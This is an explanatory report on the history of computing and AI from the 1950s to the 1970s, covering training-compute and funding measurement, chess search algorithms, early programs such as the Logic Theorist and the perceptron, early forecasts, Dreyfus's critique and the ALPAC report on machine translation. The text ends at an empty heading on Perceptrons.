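# Progress in Computing and AI since the 1950s: Hardware Speed, Funding and Methods

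## What is compared: computing speed, funding and methods

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds programs for tasks people do by thinking, such as reading a letter, diagnosing an illness or choosing a chess move. In the 1960s, and again in the 1980s, its promoters promised far more than their programs could do. A third and much larger boom is now under way. Records of computing speed, funding and methods can help show whether it differs from the earlier booms only in size or also in kind. Each record has its own units, and a careless comparison can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

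### Speed and total work

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine runs. A count of FLOP measures the total amount of computation, however long it takes. The two are easy to confuse in older texts, which use FLOPS for the speed and FLOPs for the count.

Training compute is a count. It is the number of operations that developers spend on training one AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it does well on data. For a run on *n* chips,

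C = n × s × u × t

where *s* is the top speed of one chip in FLOP/s, *u* the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, and *t* the length of the run in seconds. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on what goes into AI, listed Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so a single one would need about 16,000 years for the job. A hundred thousand of them would need 58 days at full speed, and longer in practice.

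Training compute can therefore grow without better hardware, because developers can buy more chips or run them longer, and they have done both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, so more chips and faster ones account for the remaining factor of about 3.6 a year.

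All these totals are estimates, many of them made by outsiders. The longest series, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the study, which has the same title, describes two methods of estimation. One counts operations from the model's design and the number of training steps, and the other multiplies chip time by chip speed and by an assumed fraction *u*, which the researchers often set at 10 per cent. If the true fraction was 30 per cent, the estimate is a third of the true figure. Both methods cover only the final training run, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used for experiments and failed attempts, so the totals understate the computing that went into a model.

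Price-performance is the computing speed one dollar buys, corrected for inflation. A machine twice as fast at twice the price leaves it unchanged. Statements about its long-run growth need to specify the unit of speed, because the choice matters a good deal. Older studies often used MIPS (millions of instructions per second), where an instruction may be an addition, a comparison or the moving of a number from one place to another. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom measured price-performance both ways and found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s per dollar. Over seventy years, the total gains at those two rates would differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

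### Growth rates

Researchers usually quote growth as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every T months, a year holds 12/T doublings, and the yearly growth factor is

g = 2^(12/T)

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(120/T) over ten years. That is 2^6, or 64, for a doubling time of 20 months, and 2^20, or about a million, for a doubling time of 6 months. These doubling times are close to those Sevilla and colleagues found for training compute before and after 2010, respectively.

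| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 32-fold |
| 20 months | 1.5-fold | 64-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | about 1 million-fold |
| 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 42 billion-fold |

The last row is included as a caution about estimates based on few systems. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated from 15 systems that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla and colleagues used several times as many systems and found a doubling time closer to 6 months. Over a decade, the shorter doubling time implies about 40,000 times as much growth. The slower trend before 2010 is also uncertain. It is based on 19 systems spread over almost six decades, and the study's range for the doubling time, 17 to 29 months, corresponds to between 18-fold and 130-fold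 growth per decade.

### Moore's law

The best-known growth rate in computing concerns neither speed nor total work. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. (A transistor is the tiny electronic switch from which chips are built.)

Gordon Moore, who ran research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, originally made a claim about cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But past a certain point, the added complexity ruins so many chips during manufacture that the cost per component rises again, so at any given time one number of components per chip is cheapest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50, noted that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He extrapolated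 from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years, which cut the predicted growth over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. Many writers, including Sevilla and colleagues, mistakenly cite the 1965 article for the two-year rate. The largest microprocessors kept to that rate from 1971 to 2010, according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law*. The museum also says the forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the industry took it as a target.

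The same page treats a doubling of transistors as a doubling of computing power, which is a common shortcut. The shortcut had a basis, since Moore had pointed out in 1965 that smaller structures can run faster on the same power per unit of area. But a chip's speed also depends on how fast its transistors switch, what the designer uses them for and whether a program can keep them in use. Chip speed is also only one factor in a training run, as the Grok 4 arithmetic shows.

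### The kinds of money

"AI funding" covers at least four things. A research grant funds a stated project at a university or institute and goes mostly to salaries and machine time. Venture capital buys shares in a young company, which may spend the money over several years, a good part of it on sales staff. A company's research budget is a yearly running cost. Capital expenditure buys assets that last, such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

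Adding up investment in AI companies, their spending on computing and cloud providers' capital expenditure counts the same dollars more than once. Suppose investors put $100 million into an AI company, the company spends it all on renting computers for research, and a cloud provider, relying on that rent, builds a $100 million data centre. The three sets of books show a total of $300 million, but only one $100 million data centre has been built. Something like this happens on a large scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, notes that the leading AI companies' computing bills are largely for rented cloud capacity, while the cloud providers record the cost of building that capacity as their own capital expenditure.

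Capital spending and research spending can also overlap within a single firm. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024), from the US government's statistics office for science, excludes the purchase of long-lived research equipment from a company's research expense but includes the yearly depreciation on it. A firm that buys a $30 million computer for its laboratory and writes it off over five years reports $30 million of capital expenditure at the time of purchase and $6 million of research expense in each of the five years. Adding the two series therefore counts the computer twice, as $60 million of spending.

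Much of the money counted in investment totals never reaches a laboratory. Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI in 2025 at $581.7 billion, of which $344.7 billion was private investment such as venture capital. The rest was mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings, and when one company buys another, the price goes to the previous owners. The database behind Stanford's figures also leaves out an estimated $184 billion that Chinese state-run investment funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

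Capital expenditure also does not measure research. Epoch AI describes AI capital expenditure as approaching $1 trillion a year and judges that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories. A data centre used all day to answer customers' questions is more or less a factory, and its cost should be compared with that of other factories.

The United States has surveyed company research since 1953, but NCSES added questions about AI only in the 2018 edition, so there is no official series for company AI research during the first two booms. NCSES's total for company research, $722 billion in 2023, covers every field from drugs to aircraft. The totals are also not fully comparable across years, because in 2023 some companies stopped reporting spending that did not fit the survey's definition of research, and the agency did not revise the earlier years. In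 the university figures, NCSES counts some money twice when one university passes it on to another.

The safest funding comparisons across decades use the same kind of money, such as grants with grants or research budgets with research budgets. Dividing a data-centre budget from the 2020s by a research grant from the 1960s gives an impressive but misleading number, because it compares spending on buildings with spending on salaries.

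### Constant dollars

Prices in the United States have risen almost twelvefold since the mid-1950s, so raw dollar figures exaggerate growth. Constant dollars correct for this by restating every amount at the prices of one chosen year. With the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks what households pay, the rule in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* is

price in year 2 = price in year 1 × (CPI in year 2 ÷ CPI in year 1)

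The index stood at 27.2 in 1956 and at 321.9 in 2025, so a $10,000 grant from 1956 is worth $10,000 × 321.9 ÷ 27.2, or about $118,000, in 2025 dollars. Adjusting for inflation makes a large difference over long periods. Conor Gowder, writing for the policy group SSTI, reports that total American research spending rose by nearly 16,000 per cent (about 160-fold) over seventy years in current dollars, but by about 1,670 per cent (about 18-fold) after inflation.

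The result depends somewhat on the price index. Economists often prefer the GDP deflator for research spending because it covers the prices of everything the economy produces. Between 1956 and 2000, the consumer price index (CPI) rose 6.3-fold and the deflator 5.2-fold, based on the table in *Science and Engineering Indicators 2008* (2008). A 1956 grant restated in 2000 dollars is therefore about a fifth larger with the CPI than with the deflator. This difference hardly matters when the question is whether budgets grew tenfold or a thousandfold.

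Neither index shows how much computing the money bought, because consumer prices rose while the price of a computing operation fell steeply. A constant-dollar budget measures what a society gave up for AI research. Working out how much computing that budget bought also requires price-performance, the amount of computing per dollar.

### Search, expert systems and deep learning

The methods differ in what the programmer has to supply and what is left to the machine. Choosing a chess move shows the difference.

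In a chess search program, the programmer supplies the rules and a formula for scoring positions. The machine generates its possible moves, the opponent's replies and the answers to those, scores the position at the end of each line, and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. Shannon (1950) laid out this design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. His formula gave a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with further terms for the placing of the pieces, as summarised in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997). Such a score is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that can be wrong. Search is difficult because of combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possibilities as the program looks further ahead. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means 810,000 lines of play, and looking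 six ahead means 729 million. Brute-force search examines them all. Shannon preferred what he called a type B strategy, which follows only the plausible lines, as described in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*. This reduces the number of lines the machine must examine, but the programmer must specify what counts as plausible.

An expert system applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. To build one for chess, a programmer would interview a grandmaster and write down rules such as "if the opponent's king has lost its pawn cover and your queen can reach it, then consider an attack". The program checks which rules fit the position and chains their conclusions together. It does little looking ahead, and all its chess knowledge has to be entered by hand. Building it mainly takes the time of specialists and the people who interview them, so faster chips help less than they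 do with search. Search and expert systems both belong to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people have written.

Deep learning starts from a neural network, a very long calculation arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. The programmer supplies the layout, a large collection of examples (such as chess positions with the moves strong players chose) and a measure of error. The machine then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The programmer does not specify that a queen is worth nine pawns. If the network ends up treating queens as valuable, that valuation is spread over many weights and is hard to identify. Deep learning shifts the expense to data and training compute. The training-compute series does not cover most early AI because a chess program with a hand-written scoring formula has no training run and does its computing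 during the game. Some programs combine families of methods. AlphaGo, the Go program with which Sevilla and colleagues begin their trend of very large training runs, used both neural networks and search.

### AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it both fall sharply. Interest is hard to measure, and high inflation makes funding figures especially easy to misread. The consumer price index rose from 44.4 to 82.4 between 1973 and 1980. A research programme with the same dollar budget throughout would have lost 46 per cent of its purchasing power, though its accounts would show no cut.

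## 1950 to 1969: search programs, military grants and early forecasts

In 1956 one of the first AI programs ran on the JOHNNIAC, a two-and-a-half-ton computer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. BRL's *JOHNNIAC* (1961), an entry in an Army laboratory's survey of computers, gives 25 microseconds for an addition and 400 for a multiplication, or 40,000 additions or 2,500 multiplications a second. The main memory held 4,096 words of 40 bits, about 20 kilobytes. A magnetic drum held three times as much, but reaching a word on it took more than 60 times as long. The machine had no floating-point circuits, so programmers had to build each floating-point operation out of several simpler instructions, and a rating in FLOP/s does not apply directly.

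Those speeds date from after RAND's engineers fitted a faster transistor adder, so the first AI runs were probably slower. The Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC CPU* gives the machine's cost as $470,000, about $5.6 million in 2025 dollars when converted from 1956 prices. RAND kept it running until February 1966, and it logged over 50,000 hours, according to a timeline reproduced in Thelen's *Johnniac*. Because the machine was so small, much of the early AI work went into avoiding computation.

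### Minimax and Shannon's two strategies

Shannon's chess design chose moves by a rule now called minimax. In his small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. The scoring formula gives each position a number, high if it favours White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so each White move is worth only the minimum of its three scores. The minimums are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search works backwards from the final positions, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

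A machine that could search every line of play to the end of a chess game would play perfectly and need no scoring formula. Shannon estimated that a typical game allows 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, calculating the first move would take more than 10^90 years. A practical program therefore has to stop early and use a heuristic formula to score the positions it reaches.

Shannon's type A strategy examines every line of play to a fixed depth. He estimated that looking ahead three moves by each side would mean scoring about a billion positions. At one microsecond per position, which he called "very optimistic", the machine would need more than 16 minutes per move. The JOHNNIAC took 25 microseconds for one addition. If scoring a position took as long as 1,000 additions, which is only a guess, the JOHNNIAC would have needed about nine and a half months per move.

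Type A would also have played badly. If the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's, the formula scores White as a queen ahead, even though Black recaptures on the next move. Shannon's type B strategy follows a line, within limits, until the exchanges are over, and only then scores the position. It also ranks moves by how forcing they are, with checks, captures and threats near the top, and a move must rank higher to be examined as the search goes deeper.

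Shannon took encouragement from experiments by Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud. One master considered 44 positions before choosing a move, compared with a billion for a type A program. But Shannon also saw a risk in copying the masters, because a crude filter would throw out a sacrifice that looks bad at first sight even when it is the best move.

### What a faster machine buys

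Suppose each position offers *b* legal moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move. The number of lines is

N = b^d

A machine *k* times as fast can examine *k* times as many lines in the same time, so its depth grows by

Δd = log k ÷ log b

For chess, the usual estimate of *b* is now about 35, a little above Shannon's 30. A tenfold faster machine therefore gains log 10 ÷ log 35, or about 0.65 of a move. If speed doubled every two years, a program using plain minimax would gain about one move of look-ahead per decade. Because of this combinatorial explosion, exponential growth in hardware speed produces only linear growth in search depth.

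Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions a program must score, without any loss of accuracy. In Shannon's small example, the program has already found that White's first move is worth +1. Suppose the first Black reply it examines to the second move scores −7. The second move is then worth at most −7, whatever the other two replies score, so the program can skip them. The same happens with the third move if the reply scoring −6 comes up first. The program scores five positions instead of nine and chooses the same move as before. In a deeper search, it keeps track of alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score to which Black can already hold White. It drops a line as soon as these two bounds meet or cross.

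The best possible saving follows from what the program has to prove. To show that White can get at least a score *v*, it needs one good White move at each White turn, tested against every Black reply. To show that White can get no more than *v*, it needs one good Black reply at each Black turn, tested against every White move. For an even depth *d*, each proof takes b^(d/2) lines, and they have one line in common, so the total is

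N = 2 × b^(d/2) − 1

For three moves per position and a depth of two, this formula gives the five positions in the example. For 35 moves per position and a depth of six, it gives 85,749, compared with 1.8 billion for plain minimax. Because the exponent is halved, a machine ten times faster can search about 1.3 moves deeper, twice the gain with plain minimax.

| Gain in speed | Extra moves, plain minimax | Extra moves, ideal alpha-beta |
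|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 million-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1 billion-fold | 5.8 | 11.7 |

Alpha-beta saves the most work when the program examines the best move first at every turn, but a program that could do that reliably would hardly need to search. With the worst ordering, it saves nothing. Real programs fall somewhere between, and a good rule of thumb for ordering moves can speed up the search as much as a much faster machine would. Shannon's paper does not include alpha-beta, which helps explain why he and the programmers after him preferred selective search. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, that preference lasted until the 1970s, when faster processors and better algorithms made full search the stronger method.

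### The Logic Theorist

The program that ran on the JOHNNIAC in 1956 searched for proofs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed the Logic Theorist with the RAND programmer Clifford Shaw, and they tested it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived logic from a handful of axioms. A program that simply deduced everything it could from the axioms would drown in irrelevant theorems. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, using three methods:

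- Substitution: look for an axiom or proved theorem that becomes the goal when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known result of the form "A implies B" and make A the new goal.
- Chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a known "A implies B" and make "B implies C" the new goal.

Theorem 2.01 of the *Principia* states that if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*. It can be proved by substitution alone. One of the axioms is "(A or A) implies A", and putting not-*p* in place of A gives "(not-*p* or not-*p*) implies not-*p*". The *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so "not-*p* or not-*p*" means "*p* implies not-*p*", which gives the theorem. Harder theorems needed a chain of new goals, each of which could branch into several more.

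The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Its designers listed it as a co-author when they wrote up their results. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* apparently would not publish a paper by a machine, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*.

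Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory, but the logician Hao Wang soon showed that it needed a different method rather than a bigger computer. He used a decision procedure, a fixed routine that settles every problem of a given class, and for theorems this simple it worked much better than heuristics, or rules of thumb. In a 1963 survey quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Shannon pointed out that many problems have no suitable decision procedure, and that writing one takes a deep understanding of the problem. Heuristics were attractive because they might work where nobody had that understanding.

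### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon tried to separate the method of search from the subject matter. Their General Problem Solver, which first ran in 1957, used means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that reduced differences of that kind. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a subgoal of making the operation applicable and worked on that subgoal in the same way.

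*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* traces the program through a small logic exercise, turning "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so the program applies a rule for swapping them. The left half now contains an "if-then" where the goal has an "or". The program tries a rule that does not fit, then rejects the subgoal of making it fit because that would be no easier than the problem it already has. Another rule turns "if not-P then Q" into "P or Q". A last swap gives the goal, "(Q or P) and R".

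Newell and Simon meant the General Problem Solver to be both a model of how people solve problems and a useful program. Only its control procedure was general. For each new subject, someone had to supply the operations, a way to describe states, and a table showing which operation reduces which difference. This was manageable for puzzles with few operations. When there were many operations and it was unclear which difference mattered most, the program again faced a combinatorial explosion.

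### Programs that adjusted their own numbers

Shannon had suggested in 1950 that a higher-level program might change the weights in a chess formula according to the results of its games, though he thought the known methods impractical. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made the idea work for checkers (draughts). His program scored a position with a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each *x* measures some feature of the position, such as freedom of movement, and each *w* is its weight. The program scored the current position directly and then again by looking ahead with minimax. Since the second score rested on more of the game, it served as a correction to the first. If the direct score tended to come out too low when a certain feature was present, the program raised that feature's weight. It also stored positions with their look-ahead scores. When a later search ended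 at a stored position, it could use that score and in effect see further than it had searched.

Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that his program needed 8 or 10 hours of machine time to learn to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features. He did not know how much weight each feature should have, so the program worked that out.

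In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player. Many people concluded that checkers was "solved", and researchers largely ignored it for over 25 years, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. But Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that the program still could not outplay the masters, even though alpha-beta and other forms of pruning let it look much further ahead.

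Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the most important of the early neural networks, learned from labelled examples. In its simplest form it takes a set of inputs, say light sensors that are on (1) or off (0), multiplies each by a weight, and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. After each example, the learning rule changes every weight by

Δwᵢ = η × (t − y) × xᵢ

where *t* is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), *y* is the perceptron's answer, *xᵢ* is the input and *η* sets the size of the step. A correct answer changes nothing. Suppose a picture of the letter T turns on three sensors with weights 0, 1 and −2. The sum is −1, and with a threshold of zero the perceptron wrongly answers "no". With a step of 1, the rule adds 1 to each of the three weights, the sum rises to 2, and the perceptron now recognises that T. The change may spoil its answers to other pictures, so the training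 runs through the examples repeatedly. If any setting of the weights and threshold gets all the examples right, the rule (which adjusts the threshold in the same way) will find one after a finite number of corrections.

Often no such setting exists. For example, no setting makes a perceptron answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold by itself. The threshold could not be negative, because with both inputs off the sum is zero and the answer must be "no". The two weights together would then also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron would wrongly answer "yes" when both inputs are on. A network with more layers can do the task, but Rosenblatt's rule does not specify how to correct the weights in the earlier layers. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved further limits of this kind in a 1969 book.

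Simulated neural networks were also too small. Shannon noted in the 1963 survey that they had at most a few thousand neurons, while the brain was then estimated to have about ten billion. He added that nobody would know how to connect ten billion components even if they were available, and he expected nothing spectacular from this research for a decade or two.

### From a summer grant to ARPA

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring researchers together for a summer to work on machine intelligence. He applied to the Rockefeller Foundation in 1955 with Shannon, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation's officers were sceptical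 but gave $7,500 (about $89,000 in 2025 dollars), mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, while companies paid for their own staff.

The military was already paying for much of the research. The Air Force funded the Logic Theorist almost entirely, through RAND. It shared the cost of Newell and Simon's later work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology with the Office of Naval Research. The Navy also paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch. In return, they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students. In about 1960, an internal report at IBM, a potential commercial patron, argued against broad support for AI.

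The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set up an office for computing research under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. At MIT, ARPA supported Project MAC, whose main subject was time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. The project spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That share, about $770,000 (about $8 million in 2025 dollars), was around 90 times the Dartmouth grant after inflation, though it covered a full year and the grant covered a single summer.

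Separate figures for AI funding are rare in this period because much of ARPA's support came through larger programmes like Project MAC. Historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, repeats a claim that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's money went to MIT and to Stanford, where McCarthy had moved, without formal competitive review or a commitment to specific results. Haigh thinks Carnegie was at first well below their level, but the National Research Council counts Carnegie and MIT as the two early centres.

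Although these sums were large for the researchers, they were small by military standards. Armed-forces agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, and Haigh judges that AI received little compared with projects such as the SAGE air-defence network. ARPA could fund a handful of laboratories generously without much effect on its sponsors' budgets. The laboratories had few other sources of money, since AI had produced almost nothing that a company could sell.

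### The forecasts

Simon made his first famous forecasts after dinner at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that machines would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no date. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

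In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But he went on to say that people would keep rough physical work, the control of some machinery such as earth-moving equipment, some open-ended problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser argues from this passage that Simon may not have been predicting machines with general human ability.

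The passage does not quite support that reading. Simon was applying the principle of comparative advantage, which divides work by relative efficiency. Suppose a machine can replace either a hundred clerks or two bulldozer drivers. It is better than a person at both jobs, but while such machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them in the office and leave the bulldozer to a person. People can therefore keep jobs even in an economy where machines are technically better at everything. Simon's economic forecast was milder than the famous sentence suggests, but his technical forecast was about as strong as it sounds. Haigh also quotes him in 1960 as expecting machines to be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. No such machines existed by 1980.

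In 1959 I.J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that this would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" of progress that would leave science and technology to machines. In 1962 he estimated a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was about fifteen years later than his central estimate in 1959.

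Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

A much more extreme forecast is attributed to Minsky, but it is doubtful that he made it. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw and invented other quotations. Muehlhauser also points out checkable errors in the article, which misspells the robot's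 name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says Shakey could roam the moon for months when it could barely manage a straight corridor.

None of this proves what Minsky said in conversation. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that success might take anything from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. The quotation is too weak to use as evidence of what researchers believed in 1970, but Simon's and Good's published forecasts support the case for early overconfidence without it.

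Those forecasts may not have been typical, though. Most early AI papers contain no dated forecasts, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Two years before he began distributing ARPA's money, Licklider cited an Air Force study estimating that machines would do little military thinking by themselves before 1980, but he allowed that the wait might be 500 years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines of adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50.

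### Dreyfus's critique

The most substantial criticism at the time came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND paper. He argued that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had followed the same pattern of quick success on simple cases and then stagnation. He compared researchers who took the early successes as first steps towards general intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

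Dreyfus's explanation was that people do not think the way the programs worked. A chess master has a background sense of the whole board, which draws attention to a promising area before the master starts counting out moves. Someone listening to a conversation understands an ambiguous word from the situation, without running through a list of definitions. And people often see what is essential in a problem before they start on it, whereas a program has to find this out by trial and error. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write these abilities down as rules. If he was right, adding rules and speeding up search would not remove the obstacle that had stopped the existing programs.

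This contradicted the Dartmouth conjecture, but the psychology alone does not establish the conclusion about machines, because a machine might play chess well by search even if people do not. Shannon had made this point in 1950, writing that a chess program should suit the computer's strengths and need not copy human thought. The argument from psychology is stronger for language and everyday situations, where nobody had anything like a list of legal moves or a definition of winning.

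AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus's report, but Papert replied at length in a 1968 MIT memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, accusing Dreyfus of misunderstanding both computers and the programs he criticised. The best-known response was a 1967 chess game in which Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus. His opponents enjoyed the result, but it did not refute him, because he had claimed only that no program existing in 1965 could play even amateur chess.

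Historians still disagree about which side argued better. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers, but when he read the report he found that its criticisms were largely correct and that many of the replies misstated them. He concedes that hindsight may have swayed him, and that Dreyfus was partly to blame because he wrote that "digital computers" could not do things when he meant computers running the symbolic programs of the day.

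Dreyfus could cite Shannon, one of the field's founders, in his support. In a 1961 panel discussion, Shannon had said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function and groups of components did the work together. He thought engineers would almost certainly have small enough components within a decade, but he was much less sure that anyone would know how to design the machine.

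## 1966 to 1980: funding cuts and the dispute over a first AI winter

Machine translation was the first field close to AI to lose most of its funding. Over about ten years, American government agencies had spent some $20 million (around $200 million in 2025 dollars) on machine translation, mostly from Russian, and closely related work. By 1964 the sponsors wanted outside advice, and at their request the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

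### ALPAC and machine translation

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) included evidence from a reading test. A research contractor gave readers Russian scientific documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's translation system, and the same output corrected by an editor. Readers of the machine versions did worse on every measure than readers of the human translation.

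| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing also used up most of the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translation cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for staff translators and $33 for contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, cost $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its text better. The average document took 109 days to get through the Air Force system.

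The translation programs made errors that a human translator would avoid. One system turned the guinea pigs in a Russian article on space biology into "maritime piglets", the literal meaning of their Russian name. Another printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants grown from seed, because the Russian word has both meanings and the program lacked the knowledge that bows do not grow from seed. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, told the committee that the basic knowledge needed for fully automatic translation was still missing and that nobody could say when it would come.

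Early results had hidden the difficulty of machine translation. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a system on simple, selected sentences about subjects such as crude oil. Its English was more readable than what four systems produced from ordinary scientific text ten years later. In his 1965 critique, Dreyfus had described the same pattern of quick success followed by stagnation.

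ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The whole US government spent about $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect translation program could have saved only a modest sum.

The committee did not want to end research on language, but its reviewers feared that the report would do so. Pierce therefore added a statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. In *Machine Translation*, a history of the field, Hutchins judges that the report effectively ended most research funding for the next decade. Hutchins (1996) adds that most of the funded research on language processing had aimed at full-scale translation, so the cuts also affected much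 of the wider field.

The government probably did not cancel all its funding for translation projects, although a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted by Muehlhauser, says it did. Nelson (1967), reporting on ALPAC's findings, listed the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions that still had projects. The Air Force kept using its translation machine until 1970 and then replaced it with a newer system. Hutchins (2014) points out that the output was poor but satisfied many readers who wanted a rough version quickly.

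### *Perceptrons* and the XOR problem

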